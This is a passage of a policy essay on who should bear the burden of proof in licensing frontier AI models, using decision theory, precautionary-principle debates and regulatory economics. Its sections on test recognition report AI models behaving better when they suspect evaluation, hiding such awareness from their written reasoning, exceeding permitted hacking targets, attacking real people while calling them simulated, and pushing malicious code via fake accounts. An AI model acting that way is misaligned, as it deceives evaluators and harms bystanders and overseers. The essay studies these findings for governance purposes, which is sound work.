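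Showing that a model falls below a capability threshold has become harder with each new model. In a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, a commenter quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's test results. Anthropic judged that the model was below its threshold for automated research, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". It based this judgment mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work and found it far from able to replace them, and it admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for the judgment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still put the model "well below" the company's own researchers and engineers.

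In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he complains that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. Experienced researchers' impressions are evidence, and perhaps the best available, but neither an authority nor a court can easily check them.

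### Models that recognize tests

AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and published the results on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one test. The model may not have acted on that thought, so the figure does not measure how many results were misleading.

Anthropic tried to measure how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and makes a different choice as a result. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this had happened. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for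 three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an authority does not know how far to discount the test results.

A small experiment suggests that models can behave better when told they are being evaluated. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and, in some runs, told them in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These numbers are tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one environment. They are consistent with an earlier finding, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming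 a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior.

Reading the model's written reasoning does not solve the problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

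All this makes good test results hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned, in a note added to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

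Bad test results are more informative than good ones when a model thinks it is in a simulation. During an AISI hacking test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often gave unsound reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

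Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the change. If this disagreement remained unsettled, a developer could not meet its burden of proof under licensing, and the authority could not meet its own under designation.

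### Capabilities that tests fail to bring out

A model can also score too low without deliberately underperforming, because testers have not found the right prompts or tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains as techniques applied to a finished model, such as better prompting or access to tools. Most of the techniques surveyed matched the gains from more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Additional training to add such a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

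The model a developer tests today may therefore be weaker than the version its customers use a year later. A good safety case needs a margin for this. The developer might show, for example, that the model would remain below the threshold even if it were trained with five times as much computing power. Makers of modest models could often show this by pointing to larger models that have already passed through review. The maker of the largest model has no such comparison, so the margin is hardest to show for the largest models, which matter most.

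### Who holds the evidence

The developer has the weights, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best performance from a model, while an outside authority sees what the developer gives it. Even with good access, outsiders may have to rely on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

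The best argument for putting the burden of persuasion on developers is that they can produce evidence the authority cannot. Suppose nobody has tested the 10% model with a week of computing time. The developer could run that test tomorrow, but the authority could not. If the authority bears the burden, the developer benefits from the missing result. Shifting the burden to the developer means it must run the test or lose. A right to see the developer's records would not help the authority, because a test that nobody has run leaves no records. The argument does not assume that the developer is hiding anything, although a burden on the authority may also encourage firms to avoid running such tests.

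The reply is that the party with the information also chooses what others see. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but someone who read both versions would have been much less sure that the company was below a threshold of two.

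*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competing developers. That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still state its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the earlier review of Opus 4.6, but did not use it. A regulator could read such material in confidence, but someone would still have to decide how much of it a judge, a rival expert or the public could see.

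When developers select the evidence, the better remedy is to stop them from choosing their own tests. Putting the burden of persuasion on the authority would leave it to build its case from the same selected material. A statute could keep that burden on the developer and let outside evaluators, with full access to the model, decide what to test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this access must include the model's internal workings, because otherwise governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

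An outside body sometimes knows more than the developer. An authority may have classified intelligence about how attackers use a model, and it can compare companies that keep secrets from one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It would make little sense to require one developer to prove facts that only a comparison across companies could reveal.

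### Whether proof of safety amounts to a ban

Some people who worry about AI want developers to prove beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. Critics reply that this would amount to a ban, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. They argue that officials who took the requirement literally would refuse every application. If officials were less strict, critics expect that developers would either submit thousands of pages that only a large company could afford to produce and that show little about safety, or prove something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never uses a particular slur. These critics think anyone who wants a ban should ask for one openly.

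Supporters answer that legal proof does not require certainty. Courts convict people of murder on evidence that leaves some doubt, and regulators approve aircraft that could still crash. Regulators could also accept evidence other than test scores, such as an argument that a particular training method does not produce deceptive models. Even some people who agree that developers should carry the burden prefer the term "burden of evidence", because a company can realistically report only that skilled people spent a certain amount of effort attacking the model and found no serious problem.

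Critics are right that some standards would be impossible to meet, but, as supporters argue, not all would be. A model that cannot complete an hour's programming task would meet nearly any standard, because it is nowhere near able to build a successor. For a borderline model, the outcome would depend on the number set in the statute.

Take the 10% model again, and suppose that its developer now commissions further tests. Each would catch a dangerous model 70% of the time, provided the model did its best. But one dangerous model in five recognizes tests and deliberately does badly in all of them. If every result is clean and a safe model always gives a clean result, the probability *p* that the model is over the line after *n* tests is

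p = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ) / [0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ) + 0.9]

| Clean tests | Probability that the model is over the line | Highest whole-number standard the developer meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 97% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 97% |
| Any larger number | Never below 2.2% | 97% |

A law requiring developers to "prove it is safe" could mean that the authority must be more than 95% sure of safety, or that it must be 99% sure. The 95% threshold would let the developer release this model after one clean test, but the 99% threshold would ban it however many such tests the developer ran, because more of the same tests cannot catch a model that conceals unsafe behavior in all of them.

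The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A 99% standard of safety favors acting early, at least for models near the line, and a rule that makes the authority prove danger favors waiting. How high the standard should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

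Better methods could also turn a ban back into a licence requirement. If examining the model's internal workings let evaluators cut the share of dangerous models that escape every test from one in five to one in twenty, enough clean results would lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. The developer could then meet the 99% standard after three tests.

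## Which burden fits deep uncertainty

A simple formula can convert the harm from each kind of mistake into a standard of proof, but it only works if someone can assign a probability to the danger, which people often can't do for frontier models.

### The break-even probability

Let *L* now be the loss from a false clearance and *B* the benefit lost through a false stop. If *p* is the probability that a model is over the danger line, allowing the model has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

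p > B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Suppose that wrongly stopping the 10% model would cost $1 billion and wrongly clearing it would cost $99 billion. The break-even probability is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the authority should stop the model. Allowing it has an expected cost of $9.9 billion, against $0.9 billion for stopping it. Now suppose that the test results are the same, but the model is more useful and the possible accident smaller, so that *B* is $20 billion and *L* is $80 billion. The break-even probability rises to 20%, and the authority should allow the model, at an expected cost of $8 billion rather than $18 billion.

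The right standard of proof depends only on how bad the two possible mistakes are relative to each other. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against the usual defense of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is that the stakes in a criminal trial are high. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and if both mistakes become worse by the same factor, the right standard stays the same. Likewise, someone who wants a strict standard for AI has to argue that a false clearance is much worse than a false stop, not just that the stakes are enormous. Requiring 95% confidence that a system is safe makes sense if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false stop, and requiring 99% makes sense if it is 99 times as bad. "More likely than not" is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

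A dangerous model may also do a lot of good, so *L* should be its harm minus its benefits. *B* should include both the developer's lost revenue and what users lose, and it will be small if users can buy a similar model elsewhere.

### When the default decides

A statute usually sets the standard of proof in advance, not according to the costs for each model. Suppose that licensing allows only models with *p* below *a* = 1%, and designation stops only those with *p* above *b* = 50%. Licensing then blocks the 10% model by default and designation allows it by default, whatever the costs.

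| Costs | Break-even probability | Better choice | Licensing | Designation | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = $1 billion, *L* = $99 billion | 1% | Stop | Stops it | Wrongly allows it | $9 billion |
| *B* = $20 billion, *L* = $80 billion | 20% | Allow | Wrongly stops it | Allows it | $10 billion |

Each regime gives the wrong result in one of the two cases. In the second case, licensing would wrongly stop any model between 1% and 20%, and designation would wrongly allow any model between 20% and 50%. Which regime does more damage depends on how many models fall in each band.

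A legislature could avoid these mistakes by setting both *a* and *b* at the break-even probability. The two regimes would then reach the same decision except in an exact tie, which is why Kaplow treats the default as irrelevant once the standard is right. Much of the dispute over who should bear the burden is therefore about the standard of proof. Supporters of designation could answer many of their critics by accepting a standard far below 50%. The FRONTIER Act already does this to some extent, since the Secretary needs only adequate evidence of a material risk.

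Kaplow suspects that courts use 50% largely because it is an obvious number to pick. Agencies that license drugs or doctors generally weigh harms and benefits instead. An AI statute could do the same by requiring the authority to stop a model when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, but the authority would still need a value for *p*.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Suppose the evaluators of the 10% model no longer agree. Some put the probability at 0.1% and others at 30%, and nobody can defend a figure in between. This is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the possible outcomes.

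In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that regulators rarely face pure Knightian uncertainty, in which they have no idea of the probabilities. More often they face "bounded uncertainty", in which they know a range but not which values within it are more likely. The uncertainty about AI may be deeper, since nobody has a full list of the possible harms. Carpenter warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The largest AI accident to date is therefore a poor guide to *L*.

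A range of probability estimates is sometimes enough to decide. If *L* is more than 999 times *B*, the break-even probability is below 0.1%, and the authority should stop the model even if the most optimistic evaluators are right. If *L* is less than about 2.3 times *B*, the break-even probability is above 30%, and the authority should allow it even if the pessimists are right. Between those ratios, the authority needs some other rule.

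An official could treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of about 15%. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. For example, treating each order of magnitude as equally likely instead would give an average of about 5%. With a break-even probability of 10%, the official would block the model under the first method but allow it under the second.

Under the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, the authority finds the highest expected cost of each option anywhere in the range, rather than an average, and picks the option for which it is lower. With *B* at $1 billion and *L* at $99 billion, allowing the model has its highest expected cost, $29.7 billion, when *p* is 30%. Stopping it has its highest expected cost, about $1 billion, when *p* is 0.1%, so the authority stops the model.

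The minimax-regret rule compares the cost of each option with the cost of the option the authority would have chosen had it known the true probability. If *p* is 30%, allowing the model costs $29.7 billion and stopping it costs $0.7 billion, so the regret from allowing it is $29 billion. If *p* is 0.1%, stopping the model costs $1 billion and allowing it costs $0.1 billion, so the regret from stopping it is $0.9 billion. The authority picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again to stop.

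The answers change as the model becomes more valuable. In the table, *L* stays at $99 billion while *B* rises. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| *B* | Worst expected cost: allow / stop | Worst-case rule | Largest regret: allow / stop | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 / 1.0 | Stop | 29.0 / 0.9 | Stop |
| 10 | 29.7 / 10.0 | Stop | 22.7 / 9.9 | Stop |
| 20 | 29.7 / 20.0 | Stop | 15.7 / 19.9 | Allow |
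| 30 | 29.7 / 30.0 | Allow | 8.7 / 29.9 | Allow |

The regret rule switches to allowing the model when *B* passes about $17.5 billion, and the worst-case rule switches at about $29.7 billion. With only two options, the regret rule always gives the same answer as the break-even formula evaluated at the midpoint of the range.

Both rules depend heavily on the highest and lowest estimates in the range. If the developer could get the 30% estimate thrown out, leaving 10% as the highest, the regret rule would switch at about $5.3 billion and the worst-case rule at about $9.9 billion. The burden of proof therefore matters again, because someone has to show which estimates should count. The developer would have to discredit the 30% estimate under licensing, whereas the authority would have to defend it under designation.

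Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends a rule that lies between optimism and pessimism. Officials identify the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider, then choose a weight, α, for the worst case. In the row where *B* is $20 billion, an official should stop the model if α is more than about 59% and allow it if α is less. Farber likes the rule partly because the mathematics does not provide the weight, so elected or appointed officials have to make that value judgment openly instead of leaving it hidden in a technical analysis.

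If evidence cannot narrow the range, the burden of persuasion determines the decision. A developer that must show *p* is below 1% cannot rule out 30%, so licensing stops the model, as the worst-case rule does when *B* is small. An authority that must show *p* is above 50% fails even if it proves the pessimists right. Lowering that standard to 5% would not help, because the authority could not rule out 0.1%. Designation therefore treats the most optimistic estimate as if it were true, which is hard to defend unless the model is very valuable or the possible loss is modest.

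A third option may be better than either stopping the model or allowing it without limits. Suppose restricting the model to vetted customers would preserve 70% of its benefits and prevent 90% of the harm. With *B* at $20 billion and *L* at $99 billion, the expected cost of this limited release is at most about $7.2 billion across the range, and its largest regret is $5.9 billion. It beats the other two options under both rules. Farber describes a RAND Corporation method for finding such options by testing policies against thousands of sets of assumptions and redesigning the policies that fail. An AI authority could use this method to choose licence conditions, or the terms of an order that restricts only some users.

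There is no generally accepted method for making trade-offs in decisions such as deployment when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that avoiding an irreversible choice has extra value when better information is on its way. A government that preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot get the valley back once it builds the dam. This extra value, called option value, may make preserving the valley the right choice even if building looks better on today's estimates.

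The same can be true of AI models. Take the case in which the 10% model should go ahead, with *B* at $20 billion and *L* at $80 billion, and suppose that the developer wants to publish the weights. Publishing now has an expected cost of $8 billion. Waiting six months would cost $2 billion if the model is safe, but it would give evaluators time to run a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. The expected cost of waiting is

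0.9 × $2 billion + 0.1 × 0.3 × $80 billion = $4.2 billion

So the authority should make the developer wait, even though 10% is below the break-even probability. The benefit comes entirely from the test. If evaluators learned nothing in those six months, waiting would cost $9.8 billion, and waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 22.5% of dangerous models. A pause without a research program therefore has no option value, so people who want a pause in AI development should explain what researchers will find out during it.

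Now suppose the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers while the same test runs. If the model fails the test, the developer withdraws it after a tenth of the harm has happened. The expected cost falls to about $3 billion, less than the cost of waiting, so the authority should allow this release.

| Decision | What people can undo | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
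| Hosted access | The developer can withdraw the model from every user | Harm already done, and anything users have learned from the model |
| Internal use | The developer can stop the work and repair its systems | Changes nobody noticed, and successors that the model helped to build and someone has copied |
| Published weights | The developer can stop distributing them | Copies that other people already hold |
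| Loss of control | People may be able to contain the system if they notice early | Potentially everything |
| A halt | The authority can lift it | The time lost |

These differences support a different burden at each stage. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model should have to show that it is safe, because the authority cannot correct a mistake. For hosted access, the case is stronger for letting the developer proceed and giving the authority power to stop the model at once. Internal use is less reversible than it looks if the model is doing AI research or if the company is slow to notice trouble, as OpenAI was in July.

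Sunstein quotes guidance in which the White House budget office suggested putting off a decision while an agency gathers data, but acknowledged that delay has drawbacks too. He points out that an agency without enough information to decide will usually also lack the information to estimate those drawbacks. The effect of waiting also depends on the regime, because the model stays off the market under licensing but remains in use under designation.

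A halt is also less reversible if rivals continue. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a competitor beyond the authority's reach will release an equally dangerous model anyway, and that this would cause the same harm. Stopping the first model then prevents only (1 − *r*)*L* in expected harm if that model is dangerous, and the break-even probability becomes

B / (B + (1 − r)L)

With *B* at $1 billion, *L* at $99 billion and *r* at 90%, the threshold for stopping a model rises from 1% to about 9.2%. The 10% model is still slightly above that, so the authority should stop it. If *r* is 95%, the threshold rises to about 16.8%, and the authority should allow the model.

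Developers have good reason to exaggerate *r*. Every company can point to its rivals, and if regulators in several countries accept the argument, all the models go ahead even though a joint halt would have been better. The formula also assumes that a second dangerous model adds no harm and that a rival's model would arrive just as soon. A delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it to prepare defenses. Competition is a reason to keep halts short and coordinate them with other countries. It also weakens the case for a strict burden in one country alone, but it does not justify ignoring the harm.

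### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about who should bear the burden when the science is unsettled. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, took the mild position that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government could follow this rule under either licensing or designation.

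The *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, went further. It applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and holds that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Nearly any new technology meets that condition, and the statement does not specify a standard of proof. Applied to AI, it could support anything from requiring a brief safety case to imposing a ban.

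International law does not generally reverse the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the International Court of Justice, which held that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting a treaty but does not by itself reverse the burden. Some scholars think a presumption of serious and irreversible damage should be enough to require precautions, but this reading does not yet have sufficient international support. A legislature that wants AI developers to bear the burden must say so in a statute.

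The best-known objection is Sunstein's (2003). *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If a halted model would have helped doctors find treatments or companies repair insecure software, halting it also endangers people, so the principle forbids that too. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains and notice hazards that come easily to mind, so they count *L* in the formula but overlook *B*.

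Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle fails as a complete guide to policy. His objection is weaker against a rule about the burden of proof, because some party has to lose when the evidence is inconclusive. But it does show that legislators should count the risks of stopping AI models when they set the standard of proof. Once a licensing hearing begins, the only issue may be whether the model exceeds the danger threshold, and nobody will have to prove what people would lose if the authority refused to license it.

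Another reply is to reserve the principle for catastrophes. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) puts the burden on the proponent, and requires near-certainty of safety, only when the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. It leaves local and recoverable harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Its main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If each new frontier model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing ruin and companies released forty a year, the chance of ruin within ten years would be about 33%. A regulator that judged each model separately might find each risk acceptable.

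Taleb and colleagues also argue that the loss from ruin is effectively infinite, which makes cost-benefit analysis useless. If *L* is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and the authority must stop any model with the slightest chance of causing ruin. But stopping a model could also carry a tiny chance of ruin, because the model might have helped to prevent an engineered pandemic, and comparing two infinite losses can't show which choice is better. Carpenter also thinks that anyone who studies the worst case should consider how people would respond to it. The argument about repeated risks still holds if *L* is very large but finite.

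Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher whose work Sunstein discusses, would follow the worst-case rule only when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up. The threat must also be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves a judgment about its probability. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because eliminating the worst cases could mean giving up very large improvements in health, safety and wealth. It is easier to meet for a delay of a year or two than for a permanent ban, because most of the gains would still arrive.

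Sunstein has become more sympathetic to precaution against catastrophe since 2003, but not to a general rule of avoiding the worst case. The abstract of his *Maximin* (2020) still calls such a rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most circumstances. One reason, he explained in 2024, is that a society that spent heavily to eliminate each of twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left to address serious harms that were 90% likely. But he also concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI as a possible example.

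Past uses of these arguments are a reason for caution. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, and Gardiner thought such crops fitted his conditions. Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. A catastrophe principle also covers less than some AI bills do. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An accident of that size would be terrible, but society would recover. The principle supports reversing the burden more strongly for systems that might escape human control altogether.

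### Adopting the law in steps

Option value applies to laws as well as to models, which supports Carpenter's suggestion that governments try registration and reporting before anything stricter. Regulators would learn from even a simple reporting rule what each additional piece of information costs companies and how useful it is, and everyone, including other governments, would benefit from those lessons.

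*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence of this kind. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, before each run. In time, they could require approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The burden on developers would grow with the danger. According to the paper, the early steps would add little work because companies already plan and assess large training runs.

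This approach has a weakness, because someone has to decide when to take the next step. The European Commission's slow review of its computing threshold shows how long even a modest change can take, and AI capabilities may grow faster than a legislature can act. A statute could reduce this problem by naming the test result that would trigger each step. Starting lightly everywhere also makes sense only if people can recover from the first serious failure, so the statute could require licensing from the start for the few irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of the most capable models, and use reporting for the rest.

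### Projects that developers never start

The break-even formula treats the set of models that reach the authority as fixed. Kaplow considers this roughly right when the only question is whether to permit some future activity, and he compares the decision to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient after an uncertain diagnosis. But the chance of a refusal also affects what people do beforehand, such as which drugs a company tries to develop. In these "mixed cases", the best standard depends on the mistakes the authority makes in the cases it decides, how much harmful activity the standard deters, and how much harmless activity it discourages.

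Suppose that a stricter licensing standard would stop two more dangerous models and nine more safe ones each year. With *L* at $80 billion and *B* at $20 billion, it would prevent $160 billion in losses and sacrifice $180 billion in benefits, so it looks like a mistake. Now suppose that developers, expecting the stricter standard, also abandon one dangerous project and four safe ones before applying. The abandoned safe projects were likely barely worth pursuing, perhaps worth $5 billion each. The standard now prevents $240 billion in losses and sacrifices $200 billion in benefits, so it is worth adopting. If developers had abandoned only the four safe projects, the standard's net loss would have grown from $20 billion to $40 billion.

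According to Kaplow, a low standard for imposing liability is best when the harmful acts are extremely damaging and easy to deter, and when the law would discourage little useful activity. Frontier AI may meet the first condition, but deterrence is less certain. A company can decide not to build a system it knows to be dangerous, but the threat of a penalty is much less effective against capabilities its engineers did not expect. The law can still give the company a reason to look for such capabilities.

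Kaplow also sees a high standard of evidence as a safeguard against governments that concentrate their resources on political opponents. After the June order against Anthropic, AI companies have some reason to want that protection. But a standard high enough to stop a vindictive official would also hinder an honest one facing a real emergency. Independent review soon after a halt would limit abuse while hindering honest officials less.

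These effects make an authority's record hard to judge, a problem that also affects error rates in drug approval. Kaplow imagines a legal system that deters every harmful act but occasionally punishes an innocent person. All of its findings of liability would be wrong, even though it had prevented all the harm. Similarly, an AI authority that had stopped only ten models, all of them safe, might be useless, or it might have deterred developers from building dangerous ones.

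## What each burden does to developers' incentives

Before any hearing, developers decide how much to test a model, which results to report and where to use it. If only the authority has to prove anything, a developer may do best by finding out as little as possible about its model. A developer that needs a licence has to test, but it may apply even when it knows its model is dangerous and hope for a lucky result.

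### Why a developer may prefer not to know

The law professor Wendy Wagner describes the first problem among chemical manufacturers in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). In American courts, people who blame a product for their cancer must produce research showing that it caused the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but Wagner explains why it usually doesn't. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because neither the victims nor the government is likely to do it instead. If the manufacturer does test and finds a long-term risk, it gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Even an exemplary testing program doesn't reliably protect it from liability.

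The argument applies to harms that appear late and are hard to trace. When a product injures people immediately, or causes a rare disease that has few other known causes, victims can often prove their case without the manufacturer's help. AI could cause both kinds of harm. A model that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's computers, but people might never learn that a model's advice helped someone make a pathogen.

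Wagner also distinguishes uncertainty that testing could remove from uncertainty that no feasible test could. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. No one will run that test, but many manufacturers had not run even basic ones. Courts put the burden of both kinds of uncertainty on the victim. An AI statute could divide them by requiring the developer to run every reasonable test, even if the authority bears the burden of persuasion on whatever remains unknown.

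Suppose the developer of the model with a 10% chance of being dangerous expects to earn $5 billion from it, and could pay $10 million for a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Under designation, the authority can demand any test result the developer has. Without a test result, it would identify a dangerous model only 20% of the time. If the developer doesn't test, the chance of a halt is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If it does, the chance is 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 7.6%. Testing therefore costs the developer $280 million in expected revenue, plus the price of the test. The developer benefits from testing only if leaving a dangerous model in use would cost the company itself more than about $5.2 billion, regardless of the harm to everyone else.

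Frontier developers already test their models extensively, and some publish unflattering results, so they generally aren't avoiding knowledge of their models' flaws today. They test partly to improve their products and partly to reassure customers and their own staff. But few of those results could have led an authority to halt a model. It is unclear whether developers would test as thoroughly if a bad result could cost them $5 billion.

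### Why a veto produces more testing

Under licensing, a developer that chooses not to find out how safe its system is gets no licence. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled the effect as a game between a firm and a regulator. Neither knows exactly how good a product is, but the firm starts with a better estimate. It can submit the product, withdraw it or pay for up to two tests, and everybody sees the results. Both players want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

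In a made-up example that fits the model, a product's quality is its chance of passing a test. Before any testing, the better of two products has an expected quality of 30% and the worse one 20%, and the regulator wants at least 32%. The firm would sell either product untested if the regulator had no veto, but a veto forces it to test. One pass raises the better product's expected quality to about 36%, which is enough, but raises the worse one's only to 27%, so the worse product needs a second pass.

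The regulator, however, can't tell the two kinds of product apart. If half of all firms start with the better product, 60% of the products that pass their first test are the better kind, and the average quality of those that pass is about 33%. The regulator approves them all, although 40% are below its standard. Carpenter and Ting conclude more generally that a veto deters the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. For an AI authority, those would be models slightly more dangerous than its standard allows.

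A veto can also reduce testing when the early results are bad. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research a little at a time. The product is either good or bad, and the company profits from approval in both cases. The company starts out knowing no more than the regulator, and both see the results as they arrive. If the company can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request, it tests only until the regulator would just be willing to approve, which is at the break-even probability. If that probability is 20%, as in one of the earlier examples, the developer of the 10% model would do no further tests.

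Now suppose the regulator can refuse approval and wait for more evidence. It then requires a lower chance of danger before approving, perhaps 5%, and promising models get more testing. But because approval is harder to get, a company whose first results are bad gives up sooner. This keeps some dangerous models off the market, along with some safe ones that had unlucky early results. An AI developer that stops seeking approval can still use the model in its own research.

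The regulator also tends to ask for too much evidence, because the company pays for it. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, which encourages the company to continue its research after bad news. If research were free and instant, this commitment would eliminate both false clearances and false stops, while leaving the company in control would let too many harmful products through. When research is slow or expensive, leaving the company in control tends to work better. AI evaluations usually take days or weeks, while clinical trials take years. This favors the veto for AI, although a developer in a close race would object that a delay of weeks is also harmful.

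Carpenter adds that a drug company's profits depend on a steady supply of new molecules, so it has good reason to behave well toward the agency that will judge the next one. The same should apply to companies that release several frontier models a year. This incentive would do less to restrain a company close to bankruptcy, or one that thought its next model would be the last that mattered.

Both models assume that the regulator sees every test, but an AI developer can run an evaluation hundreds of times in private and submit the best runs. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results still hold for private research if the company can prove what it found and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. An AI authority could approximate these conditions by requiring developers to register each test before running it, so that it would notice if a developer submitted only four results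 from forty runs.

### When it pays to apply with a dangerous model

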